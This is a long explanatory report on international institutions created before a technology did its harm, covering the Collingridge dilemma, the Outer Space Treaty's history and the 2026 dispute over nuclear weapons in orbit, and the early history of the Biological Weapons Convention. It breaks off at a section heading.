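# International institutions created before a technology did its harm, and how they have fared

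## What it means to act before the harm, and how to judge the result

An anticipatory arrangement is a treaty, an international body or an agreed pause in research created before the harm people fear from a technology has happened on any large scale. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for instance, states promised not to put nuclear weapons into orbit when nobody had yet done so. A post-disaster regime is a set of rules or a body that governments create in response to harm that has already happened. The first international convention on safety at sea, for example, dates from 1914, two years after the *Titanic* sank.

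Laws usually come after a technology has done harm, so institutions created beforehand are unusual. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage new hazards, gives cars as an example of the usual pattern, since people put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up.

Weapons specialists have called early action "preventive arms control" since the 1990s. Kumst, in *The Case for Preventive Arms Control*, traces the term to a German technology assessment study and several German peace research institutes. The idea was to judge a weapon while it was still in research, before armies had come to want it. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes restraint before a technology arrives in a form that is already military or hard to restrict. Both definitions depend on the state of the technology,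 but the state of the harm is a more useful test for a wider range of cases. When governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, those chemicals were already in refrigerators all over the world, but most of the damage people feared from them had not yet happened.

### Treaties, organisations and pauses

Governments first negotiate and adopt a treaty's text. A state signs to show that it intends to join, and becomes a party bound by the treaty when it ratifies, usually after a vote in its own parliament. The treaty enters into force once the number of states specified in the text have ratified it. Changing it later repeats much of this process. The parties agree on new wording, which as a rule binds only those that accept it, so two versions can be in force at once. Leaving is normally easy, at least in law. A party gives notice and can leave after a set period,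 which is three months under some treaties and a year under others.

Parties can also add a protocol to a treaty, a further agreement that each state can join or decline separately. According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, 127 states had ratified the 1980 convention on excessively injurious or indiscriminate conventional weapons by July 2024, but only 110 had ratified its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

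Some treaties have no organisation behind them, only occasional meetings of their parties. Others create a standing body with a secretariat (a permanent paid staff), a budget and sometimes powers of verification, meaning inspections and other ways of checking that parties keep their word. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors. An account from the Hoover Institution credits the two with building a taboo as well as a law. Permanent staff can notice that a threat has changed and alert governments. But they must be paid every year, and members can weaken an organisation they dislike by withholding money, without leaving it.

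A voluntary pause by scientists involves no states. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California set the terms for resuming the work. A pause like this needs no ratification and can start within weeks, but it relies on scientists wanting to keep their colleagues' respect and their funding. Those pressures can be considerable. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that public agencies pay for much of the research and that the researchers form small, tightly connected networks. Both pressures have less effect on a company selling a finished product.

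### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard argument about timing comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. While a technology is young, society can still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify the effort. Later the effects are plain, but by then factories, jobs, habits, dependent technologies and firms with money to lose have grown up around it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

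The difficulty of controlling a technology is easy to overstate. The fuller version of the sentence, in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, calls control "difficult, and not rarely impossible", which leaves room for success. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds a good deal of success in the decades since, and explains it by treating knowledge and control as separate conditions that need not change together. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. The exhaust of a new engine, for example, consists of gases whose effects chemists already understand, so regulators need not wait for the engine to become common. Where knowledge is poor, control may be unusually good, as it is for dangerous experiments in a few publicly funded laboratories.

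Acting early is especially hard when a harm works by a newly discovered mechanism and comes from a product that people already use everywhere. Scientists are bound to disagree about the mechanism at first, and the industry has a strong incentive to prolong the disagreement. Ozone-depleting chemicals met both conditions, so the treaty on them is a more demanding test of early action than a ban on a weapon nobody has bought.

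Collingridge's account also relies heavily on the idea that people learn about a technology by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) sets out a mathematical model in which they also learn by waiting. Further use is risky because nobody can reverse it, while waiting delays benefits that people want now. Restraint today therefore has what economists call option value, because it preserves the choice of stopping tomorrow if the evidence that arrives in the meantime is bad. How far this eases the dilemma depends on the technology. Chemists could learn a lot about ozone in a laboratory, but it is much harder to see how anyone could learn what a weapon does to a war by waiting.

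Collingridge proposed a remedy for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that the many writers who cite the dilemma seldom engage with the rest of his argument. Since early decisions will often be wrong, he wanted decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. In practice that meant keeping several technical options available and preferring many small installations to a few enormous ones. The same reasoning applies to treaties. Negotiators who write a treaty before the harm are guessing what the technology will become, and some of their guesses will be bad, so how easily parties can amend the text later may matter as much as how well it was first drafted.

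### How early is early?

"Before the harm" is a matter of degree. Neil Renic, who studies the regulation of armed conflict at the University of Hamburg, divided weapons rules by timing in a seminar at Oxford University: some come before anyone has used the weapon in battle, some while it is new and little used, and some after long and wide use. That works for weapons. To take in chemicals, reactors and laboratory techniques as well, it helps to separate technologies that do not yet exist from those that exist unused, and to make room for products in wide use whose damage scientists suspect but cannot yet prove. The result is a scale of four steps:

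1. before the technology exists;
2. before anyone uses it, trials and first experiments aside;
3. after limited harm, or while the damage is suspected but unproven;
4. after a disaster.

| Arrangement | Date | Step | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration against dropping explosives from balloons | 1899 | 1 | Balloons were too inaccurate to matter much, and no aeroplane had flown |
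| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 1 for bases on the Moon, 2 for nuclear weapons in orbit | Nobody had reached the Moon; rockets and warheads both existed |
| St Petersburg Declaration on explosive bullets | 1868 | 2 | Armies had the bullets but had not used them widely |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium and Asilomar conference | 1974 and 1975 | 2 | A few laboratories had done the first experiments |
| Law of the Sea Convention and International Seabed Authority | 1982 and 1994 | 2 | Companies had tested collecting equipment; no commercial mine existed |
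| Protocol on blinding lasers | 1995 | 2 | Such lasers were on sale, but no army had used them in battle |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 3 | Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War |
| Convention on environmental modification in war | 1977 | 3 | The United States had seeded clouds over Indochina |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1985 and 1987 | 3 | The chemicals were in wide use and their effect still in dispute |
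| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1957 | 4 for the bomb, 2 for civil reactors | Two cities lay destroyed; only a handful of power reactors were running |
| First convention on safety of life at sea | 1914 | 4 | The *Titanic* had sunk in 1912 |
| Conventions on notification and assistance after nuclear accidents | 1986 | 4 | The Chernobyl reactor had exploded that April |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 4 | Armies had used gas in the First World War and again in the 1980s |

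Some of these placings are arguable. The Biological Weapons Convention belongs at step 3 only if Japan's attacks count as limited. That is a fair description compared with the epidemics negotiators feared, but it would seem wrong to people in the Chinese cities that were attacked. The Atomic Energy Agency appears at both step 4 and step 2 because it deals with two dangers, only one of which had caused harm by 1957.

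### Survival, relevance and effect

People who call a treaty a success may mean that it has survived, that it is still relevant, or that it has had an effect. A treaty has survived if it still exists in law and has members. It is relevant if it covers the present form of the threat and can act on it. Its effect is the difference between what states, firms or scientists did and what they would have done without it.

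Suppose that forty states agree in 1960 to ban sea mines that an operator sets off by radio. Their diplomats still meet every five years, so the treaty survives. But by 1990 navies have switched to mines that respond to the noise of a ship's engine, which the treaty does not cover, so it has lost its relevance. The treaty had an effect if two navies scrapped their radio mines because of it, but not if their admirals had already given up on those mines because an enemy could jam the signal. A treaty can also have an effect without surviving, as this one would if it lapsed in 1970 after the two navies had melted down their stocks because of it.

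Survival is the easiest of the three to check, since anyone can look up a list of parties, but it proves the least. *International Nonregimes* (Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, 2007) notes that many treaties are poorly designed or implemented, so a treaty's existence does not guarantee any actual governance. A treaty can even go dormant, remaining in force while its parties stop meeting. Survival is the wrong test for a voluntary pause, because the scientists who began it meant it to end. A pause should be judged by whether adequate rules replaced it.

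### Why the record is hard to read

The most important test of an arrangement is its effect, but this is also the test for which evidence is weakest. If a danger never materialises, the arrangement may have prevented it, the danger may never have been real, or everyone may have been lucky. *Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges this uncertainty about recombinant DNA research, which went ahead under tighter laboratory rules after experts assessed the risk. No catastrophe followed, and the article accepts that this may have been the result of sound management, or of a lucky gamble preceded by a ritual.

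The difficulty is greater when catastrophes are rare. An activity with a one in 200 chance of disaster each year, and no protection, would still have about a 78% chance of going fifty years without a disaster.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 health and environmental cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, and found four genuine false alarms: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the science remained unsettled in roughly another third.

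This is good evidence that critics call warnings false alarms too readily, but weaker evidence that false alarms are rare. The definition excludes every unsettled case, so the count of four is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. An effective ban also prevents the experience that might have shown the technology to be harmless.

States may hold back from using a weapon for reasons that have little to do with a treaty. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints an argument by Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology, about poison gas in the Second World War. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers, but neither used it against enemies who could retaliate with it. On that reading, fear of retaliation was the main restraint. Scharre still thinks agreements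 play a part by setting a clear line, such as "no gas", on which rivals can coordinate.

For some cases, there is better evidence that a treaty had an effect. Researchers can compare parties with states that did not join, or search archives for programmes that officials cancelled and the reasons they gave at the time. It helps most when scientists can measure the hazard independently of the treaty, as they can with chlorine in the upper atmosphere, but they have no comparable measurement for a weapon that nobody built.

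Any judgment also depends on which cases are remembered. Dimitrov and colleagues observe that research on international agreements has looked almost entirely at agreements that were reached, so it has no control group. For example, states never concluded a treaty on coral reefs, although networks of experts, which are thought to be vital to environmental treaties, were just as active on that issue. Lists of international bodies and how they fared likewise leave out those that were proposed but never created. In 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan, proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries, but governments never created it.

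Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that failures of arms control are well remembered, while technologies that states decided not to build are largely forgotten. He points to radiological "death dust" weapons, which three governments abandoned, and to the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they dropped. Maas concedes that cost, infighting or doubts about feasibility explain many of these decisions, so not all of them count as restraint for safety's sake. Overlooking abandoned weapons makes restraint look harder than it is, just as overlooking forgotten proposals makes international agreement look easier. Nobody has measured the size of either bias. The well-known cases can therefore show in some detail how early arrangements last, adapt or decay, but not how often early attempts succeed.

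## The Outer Space Treaty of 1967

The Outer Space Treaty sets the basic legal rules for what states and companies do in space. It entered into force in October 1967 and had 118 parties by August 2026, according to the Secure World Foundation (2026), an American organisation that works on space security. No party has left. The treaty's best-known rule forbids states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. No state is known to have broken it, but in November 2026 German journalists reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to do so before the end of the year.

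### From Starfish Prime to the treaty

In July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States fired a missile from Johnston Island in the Pacific and exploded its 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 kilometres up. People in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, saw the sky turn deep red, and street lights went out in Honolulu. The damage in orbit lasted longer. The explosion released fast electrons, and the Earth's magnetic field trapped many of them in a belt around the planet. Satellites passed through the belt several times a day, and the radiation wore out their solar cells and electronics.

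Cotterell (2026) writes in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* that at least a third of the 24 satellites in orbit at the time of the test, or launched in the following weeks, suffered damage. They included Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, and Telstar 1, a communications satellite funded by the American company AT&T. Telstar 1 was launched the day after the test and failed within months. The Soviet Union carried out its own high-altitude tests that autumn, some of them during the Cuban missile crisis.

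The first legal response was the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Public alarm about radioactive fallout did more to bring about the treaty than the loss of a few satellites. The treaty still allowed a state to station a nuclear bomb in orbit, as long as the bomb did not go off.

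The United Nations General Assembly addressed that gap in October 1963 with a non-binding resolution calling on all states not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) traces this resolution through declassified papers of the Kennedy and Johnson administrations and notes that many histories omit it. A second resolution, in December, set out general principles, including that no state may claim sovereignty in space and that each state is responsible for what its nationals do there. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed draft treaties in 1966, and when states began signing the agreed text in January 1967, the two governments had already been working under most of its terms for three years.

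Starfish Prime complicates the claim that all this was anticipatory. The ban on explosions in space came after they had done limited harm, though the ban on stationing weapons there came before anyone had placed one in orbit. The Starfish warhead went up on a missile and exploded at once. The test also showed negotiators how a nuclear explosion affects satellites at a time when there were only about two dozen of them and no bank, airline or army relied on them. In Collingridge's dilemma, such knowledge arrives only after people have come to depend on the technology.

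### Why both superpowers found the ban cheap

A bomb in orbit is a poor weapon for attacking a city, although Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted in 1961 that the rockets carrying cosmonauts could carry other loads to any place on Earth. A satellite in low orbit circles the planet in about ninety minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so it comes within reach of a given target only a few times a day. Keeping one bomb always in range would take a fleet. Each bomb would have to brake and fall through the atmosphere, and would be less accurate than a missile. No one could repair it, an enemy might jam the radio link that controlled it, and a fault might drop it on a friendly country. A missile in a silo can hit the same city at any time, in about half an hour, and by 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union each had hundreds of them.

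The United States and the Soviet Union also had something to gain from the treaty. They were already photographing each other's territory from orbit, and the treaty helped settle the legality of those flights by making space free for all to use. Neither knew which of them would reach the Moon first, so a ban on claiming it as territory protected whichever country lost the race.

American military chiefs worried that they could not check whether a Soviet satellite carried a bomb. The government answered that a few hidden bombs would hardly alter the balance between two large arsenals, and that a deployment big enough to matter would be hard to hide. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1967 by 88 votes to none.

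If neither side wanted orbital bombs, their absence since 1967 is weak evidence that the treaty worked. The treaty may still have kept each side from building them out of fear that the other was doing so, a fear that has produced some other weapons that nobody much wanted. But the two sides gave up little by accepting the ban because of the state of missiles and satellites in the 1960s, and a change in either technology could mean giving up much more to keep it.

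### What states promised

Article II prohibits states from claiming any part of space, including the Moon, by declaration, use or occupation. It leaves open whether a company that digs up lunar ore may own the ore. A 2015 United States law gives American citizens that right, but some other governments dispute that the treaty allows it.

Article IV contains the treaty's arms control provisions. Its first half bars states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, including chemical and biological weapons, in orbit. Its second half is stricter but applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states must use exclusively for peaceful purposes, without military bases, weapons tests or manoeuvres. Press accounts often merge the two. The Associated Press report *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (Catalini and Toropin, 2026) describes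 the treaty as reserving all of outer space for peaceful purposes. For orbit, that language appears only in the preamble, as *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (Arms Control Association, 2026) makes clear, and a preamble does not create a ban.

Under Article VI, a state is responsible for everything its nationals do in space, including companies, and must authorise and continually supervise them. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to keep space for governments, and the United States, where AT&T already had satellites in orbit. Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by an object if it launches the object, pays for the launch, or lends its territory or launch site. Article IX obliges states to act with "due regard" for the interests of others, to avoid harmful contamination, and to consult beforehand if a planned activity might seriously interfere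 with another state's. China did not consult anyone before it destroyed one of its own satellites in a busy part of orbit in 2007.

The treaty created no organisation. A United Nations committee on the peaceful uses of space, which is older than the treaty, discusses space law and drafted the later agreements, but it works by consensus and cannot rule that a state has violated the treaty. The treaty does not provide for regular review conferences. Parties may visit each other's stations on the Moon by arrangement, but they have no such right for satellites, and Cotterell notes that neither this treaty nor any other sets out a procedure for checking whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon. The parties have never amended the treaty. An amendment needs acceptance by a majority of them, and even then Russia, for example, could stay outside any new inspection rule.

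The Outer Space Treaty's minimal institutional structure has probably helped it survive. Members pay no dues that they could withhold in protest, and they hold no conference that they could obstruct. Because the treaty requires so little of them from year to year, they have had little reason to leave.

### The gaps in Article IV

The first gap in the treaty appeared within a month of its entry into force. On 3 November 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, announced that the Soviet Union appeared to be developing a fractional-orbit bomber, a missile that enters a low orbit and brakes before it has gone once around the Earth. It could approach the United States from the south, which few American radars covered. McNamara did not accuse Moscow of a violation, because the weapon would not complete an orbit and there was no sign that the test flights carried nuclear warheads. The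 Soviet Union deployed eighteen of the missiles. In peacetime they sat in silos, where Article IV did not apply. The two countries agreed to get rid of such missiles in the SALT II arms treaty of 1979. The treaty never entered into force, but Moscow retired the missiles by 1983. By then American satellites could detect a launch from any direction, so a southern approach had lost much of its surprise.

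The ban also did not cover nuclear weapons that attack satellites from the ground. From 1964 into the 1970s, the United States kept nuclear-armed missiles for this purpose on Johnston Island, the launch site of Starfish Prime. Keeping them violated no treaty, although firing one would have violated the test ban, at least in peacetime.

The widest gap is that Article IV does not prohibit states from putting conventional weapons into orbit or firing them at satellites. The Soviet Union spent years testing a satellite that approached its target and exploded beside it. Since 2007, four states have destroyed their own satellites with missiles launched from the ground or, in the American case, from a ship.

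| State | Date | Approximate altitude | Fragments large enough to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | January 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 |
| United States | February 2008 | 250 km | Under 200 |
| India | March 2019 | 280 km | Under 200 |
| Russia | November 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 |

Fragments in lower orbits fall and burn up sooner because the thin upper air slows them more. The American debris was gone within about two years, while much of China's will stay up for decades.

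In April 2022 the United States pledged to carry out no more destructive anti-satellite missile tests. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, with China and Russia voting against, according to the Arms Control Association. The pledge was easier for the United States to make because it had already tested such a weapon successfully, but it adds a restraint that the treaty lacks, without requiring an amendment.

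### Three later agreements

Diplomats built on the treaty with separate conventions, including the Liability Convention of 1972, which expanded on Article VII. Under that convention, a launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight even if it was not at fault, but it must pay for damage in space only if it was at fault.

The Liability Convention's main test came in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that tracked ships by radar, fell out of control and scattered radioactive debris over a huge area of snow and frozen lakes in northern Canada. Canada and the United States searched for months. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars, claimed about 6 million from Moscow, and in 1981 accepted 3 million. The Soviet Union admitted no liability, and the settlement did not mention the convention. Still, a superpower paid a smaller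 neighbour for an accident in space, and the convention's clear rule that fault was irrelevant must have made refusal harder. The payment was too small to change Soviet practice, and Moscow kept launching reactors of this type until 1988.

The liability rule for damage in space has achieved less. In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, hit a working satellite owned by the American company Iridium, leaving about 2,000 trackable pieces of debris. Neither government brought a claim. Fault would have been hard to prove, since a dead satellite cannot steer and no law required either side to move its satellite.

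A claim for damage depends on knowing whose object caused it. According to the PIR Center's *Outer Space in the 21st Century* (2024), the United Nations had kept a voluntary register of space objects since 1962. The Registration Convention of 1974 made reporting mandatory. Parties must give each object's name or number, date and place of launch, basic orbit and general function. Military satellites are not exempt, but in practice states described them vaguely. Russian entries typically gave a military satellite's function as assignments on behalf of the defence ministry.

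The Moon Agreement of 1979 was the most ambitious of the three and did worst. It declared the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind", a phrase diplomats were then also writing into the rules for seabed mining. It committed its parties to set up an international regime once mining on the Moon became feasible. American business groups lobbied against it because they expected the regime to share out the proceeds. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed, and China has not joined. Fewer than twenty states belong, and Saudi Arabia has withdrawn. In 2020 the United States and seven partners adopted the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that treat mining as compatible with Article II, and dozens of states have since signed them.

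The Moon Agreement was arguably the most anticipatory of the three, because nobody could mine the Moon in 1979 and commercial mining is still not possible. But in 1967 each superpower gave up something it did not want, whereas under the Moon Agreement the countries most likely to mine were to share profits with those least likely to. Acting early kept the cost of that promise uncertain but did not make the promise attractive.

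### Debris and private constellations

The word "debris" does not appear in the Outer Space Treaty. In 1967 a used rocket stage seemed harmless because space was so empty. In 1978 two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, calculated that fragments from collisions would cause further collisions, and that debris in some orbits would eventually accumulate faster than the atmosphere could remove it. By 2025 radars and telescopes were tracking about 40,000 objects in orbit. Using statistical models, researchers estimate that there are more than a million pieces of debris larger than a centimetre. At orbital speed, a piece of that size can destroy a satellite.

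Lawyers can stretch Article IX to cover debris by calling it harmful contamination, but the article sets no limit and no penalty. The United Nations space committee adopted guidelines on debris in 2007, but they are voluntary. National licensing does more to limit debris, because Article VI obliges states to supervise their companies in space and regulators can base rules on that duty. In 2022 the American communications regulator ordered operators to remove satellites from low orbit within five years of the end of their missions, instead of the twenty-five allowed by the previous guideline.

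The number of working satellites has also grown greatly. Cotterell cites a European Space Agency estimate of about 15,800, about 650 times as many as were in orbit around the time of Starfish Prime. More than half belong to Starlink, the broadband network that the American company SpaceX began launching in 2019. Chinese companies plan networks of more than ten thousand satellites each. Russia's Bureau 1440 launched a third batch for its own network on 3 December 2026, according to *Russia's Bureau 1440 Launches 3rd Batch of Low-Earth-Orbit Broadband Satellites* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

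The drafters foresaw private satellites, which Article VI covers, but not that one firm would operate most of the satellites in orbit. The treaty also has no rules on which of two satellites on a collision course should move. In 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites, and it reminded the United States that the treaty made it responsible for SpaceX's activities in space. The United States replied that the risk had been too small to require a warning. The treaty made clear which government was responsible, but gave neither side a way to settle the dispute.

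*Space and Verification*, a paper on the Secure World Foundation's site, argues that the treaty has done little to prevent congestion and conflict in orbit. That is fair for debris and conventional weapons, but too harsh about responsibility for commercial satellites, which the treaty still assigns to governments.

### The dispute over weapons in orbit since 2024

In early 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon that would be placed in space to destroy satellites. In the 1960s, states had reasons to think they would lose little by banning orbital bombs, but those reasons do not apply to this weapon. It would not need to be accurate or pass over a city, because its targets are the thousands of satellites already in orbit. The Ukrainian news site BlackSeaNews' *Россия прекратила информировать ООН о военных спутниках после информации о скором запуске* gives a Western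 estimate that such an explosion could bring Russia at least a short-term advantage in a war, because NATO's armed forces depend on satellites far more than Russia's do. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) warns that the explosion could harm satellites indiscriminately and degrade whole orbital regions, possibly for long periods.

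In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the United Nations Security Council to reaffirm the ban. Russia vetoed the resolution and China abstained. According to Catalini and Toropin, the text also called on states not to develop such weapons, which goes further than Article IV, under which a state may lawfully build a nuclear-armed satellite if it keeps it on the ground. Russia called the resolution hypocritical, and its own proposal to ban all weapons in space "for all time" failed. It accused the Americans and their allies of opposing a full ban because they planned to deploy weapons there.

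That proposal followed a draft treaty against weapons in space that China and Russia offered in 2008 and revised in 2014. Modern Diplomacy's *Facing Current Threats to Space Security* (2026) attributes the deadlock to disagreements over verification, what counts as a space weapon and how much to prohibit. These difficulties are real, because any satellite that can approach another to repair it can also break it. The draft also left states free to develop and test ground-launched missiles that attack satellites, as China and Russia had both done.

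The Russian accusation looked stronger after 14 September 2026, when Troy Meink, the US air force secretary, said the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons". No American official had acknowledged this before. Meink did not describe the weapons, and the Arms Control Association points out that they need not be projectiles, since American methods include electronic and cyber attack. A day later the head of the Space Force, General Douglas Schiess, said they could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks", which suggests that they might also disable satellites that help an enemy aim. The United States also plans to base missile interceptors in orbit under its Golden Dome defence system. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the space-based components could cost up to $542 billion over twenty years. None of this breaks Article IV as long as the weapons are conventional.

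A Russian nuclear satellite would break the treaty. On 23 November 2026 the broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Western services believed Russia was preparing to launch one, which they called Sputnik-S. According to the reports, as summarized in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* (Lewis, 2026), the satellite had stood fully built near Moscow for several years, and warnings from early November were that Russia could launch it within sixty days. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar at Stanford University, also found that the articles variously described Russia as able to launch, intending to launch and apparently planning to launch. They did not preserve the analysts' own words about likelihood or report how confident the analysts were.

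Russia's embassy in Berlin called the story part of a propaganda campaign and said that Russia "strictly adheres" to the Outer Space Treaty (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). The Kremlin also dismissed the story (The Moscow Times, 2026, *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch*), and German officials would not confirm it. If the satellite exists and is still in storage, the embassy's claim about the treaty is correct. If a finished satellite has not flown for several years, Russia might be saving it for later use, keeping it as a bargaining chip, or it might have decided against launching it.

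By 5 December no news of a launch had appeared. A military rocket did leave the Plesetsk launch site in northern Russia on 3 December. Sputnik's *Russia Launches Soyuz-2.1b Rocket With Military Spacecraft* (2026) reports that the defence ministry described its cargo as military satellites. Bureau 1440 then announced that its broadband satellites had reached orbit, apparently on the same flight.

The United Nations register is meant to clear up this kind of ambiguity, but Russia has stopped using it for military satellites. Gohd (2026), in *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, reported the decision on 3 December. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who catalogues launches, had noticed it in Russia's recent filings. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2025) shows that Russia's mission in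 Vienna was still submitting launch data under the convention in March 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026) traces the change to a Russian law that took effect in January 2026 and removed the defence ministry's satellites from reports to the civilian space authorities. The first satellite missing from the register was Cosmos 2600, which Russia launched on 5 February. Russia's filing for that month listed only a weather satellite.

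Russia remains a party to the Registration Convention and has not conceded that it is in breach. McDowell thinks it plainly is, and told Gohd that the Russians "don't want to play anymore". The practical loss is modest so far. Radars and telescopes can still find the satellites, and BlackSeaNews reports McDowell's point that an object missing from Russia's filings is probably military. Outsiders lose the official name and stated purpose, though the old entries said little about purpose. The precedent may matter more, since *Space and Verification* argues that when states detect a breach and bring no charge, others may come to regard non-compliance as normal.

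### Checking a satellite for a warhead

On the day of the German reports, the Secure World Foundation, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the American think tank Council on Strategic Risks published a study of how states could verify Article IV. According to Cotterell's summary, the study concludes that verification is feasible but challenging, and worth pursuing even if progress is slow. The options include inspections before launch, joint trials of ways to detect a nuclear weapon in orbit, and an agreed method for handling disputed evidence.

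Inspecting a satellite for nuclear warheads is technically simplest on the ground, because the uranium or plutonium in a warhead gives off radiation that instruments can pick up at close range. But it needs the consent of the launching state, which will not want foreigners near a secret military satellite. Detection in orbit needs no consent, and in the 1980s an American satellite built to study the Sun picked up gamma rays from the reactors on Soviet radar satellites. But a running reactor emits far more gamma rays than an intact warhead, so a spacecraft looking for warheads would have to come close to its target, whose owner could easily mistake the approach for an attack.

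An earlier report by the same three organisations, from a meeting in Geneva in May 2026, advised against reopening the treaty. The Secure World Foundation prefers a layered system of measures around the existing text. The amendment rule and Russia's veto in the Security Council make it hard to see another route. In November the United States, Russia and China agreed to hold talks on nuclear risk, and Cotterell suggests that they discuss verification there. Offering to let inspectors see a satellite before launch would be a much stronger answer to the German reports than a denial, but Russia has not made that offer.

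## The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from making or keeping weapons that spread disease or use poisons from living things. It opened for signature in April 1972, entered into force in March 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. By September 2025 it had 189 parties, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper from the treaty's small Implementation Support Unit. As with the ban on bombs in orbit, the governments that wrote it thought they were giving up very little, but one of them, the Soviet Union, broke it for nearly twenty years.

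### Japan's attacks and the ban on use

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, a response to the gas attacks of the First World War, banned the use of biological as well as chemical weapons. States could still make and store both, and many joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind.

Japan signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970. In the 1930s its army set up Unit 731 near Harbin, in occupied Manchuria, where scientists bred plague, anthrax and cholera and killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. In October 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the port of Ningbo, and about a hundred people died. The army attacked Changde in the same way in 1941. In 1942 it contaminated wells and food in Zhejiang province, and thousands of its own troops fell ill when they entered the area. Estimates of Chinese deaths run from tens of thousands to several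 hundred thousand. The higher figures include epidemics that continued after the attacks, which historians can't cleanly separate from ordinary wartime disease.

The convention was only partly anticipatory, because its negotiators knew that an army had already spread disease on purpose and that people had died of it. But no one had yet used the weapons of the 1960s in an attack. These sprayed germs as a fine mist for whole populations to breathe in. In American trials over the Pacific, aircraft released live agents upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys, and the results suggested that a single aircraft could infect people across thousands of square kilometres.

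### Nixon's renunciation and the British draft

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, such as botulinum. The army had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

Nixon's advisers had told him that the weapons were of little use in battle. Most diseases take days to develop, so infected enemy soldiers could keep fighting until they fell ill. Sunlight kills many germs, and a change of wind could carry them back over the attacker's own troops. The United States did not need the weapons as a deterrent either, because it could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied the White House, also argued that because germ weapons were cheap, a rich country with a nuclear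 arsenal had good reason to discourage poorer ones from learning how well they worked.

Giving up biological weapons was also a popular political gesture that took little away from the armed forces. Protesters were condemning the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army nerve gas test site in Utah.

The judgement that biological weapons had little value was sound for a nuclear power planning a battle, but the Pacific trials had indicated that they would be alarmingly effective at killing civilians. A government that had no nuclear arsenal, or that wanted such a weapon for a long war, could conclude from the same results that they were worth having.

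The treaty began as a British proposal. Diplomats had been discussing chemical and biological weapons together without progress, because armies valued chemical weapons and would not give them up. In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons alone, and in July 1969 it presented a draft that would have let the UN secretary-general investigate complaints that a state had used them. The Soviet Union opposed separating the two until March 1971. That August, the Soviets and the Americans submitted matching drafts that left out the secretary-general's investigations.

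### A ban defined by purpose

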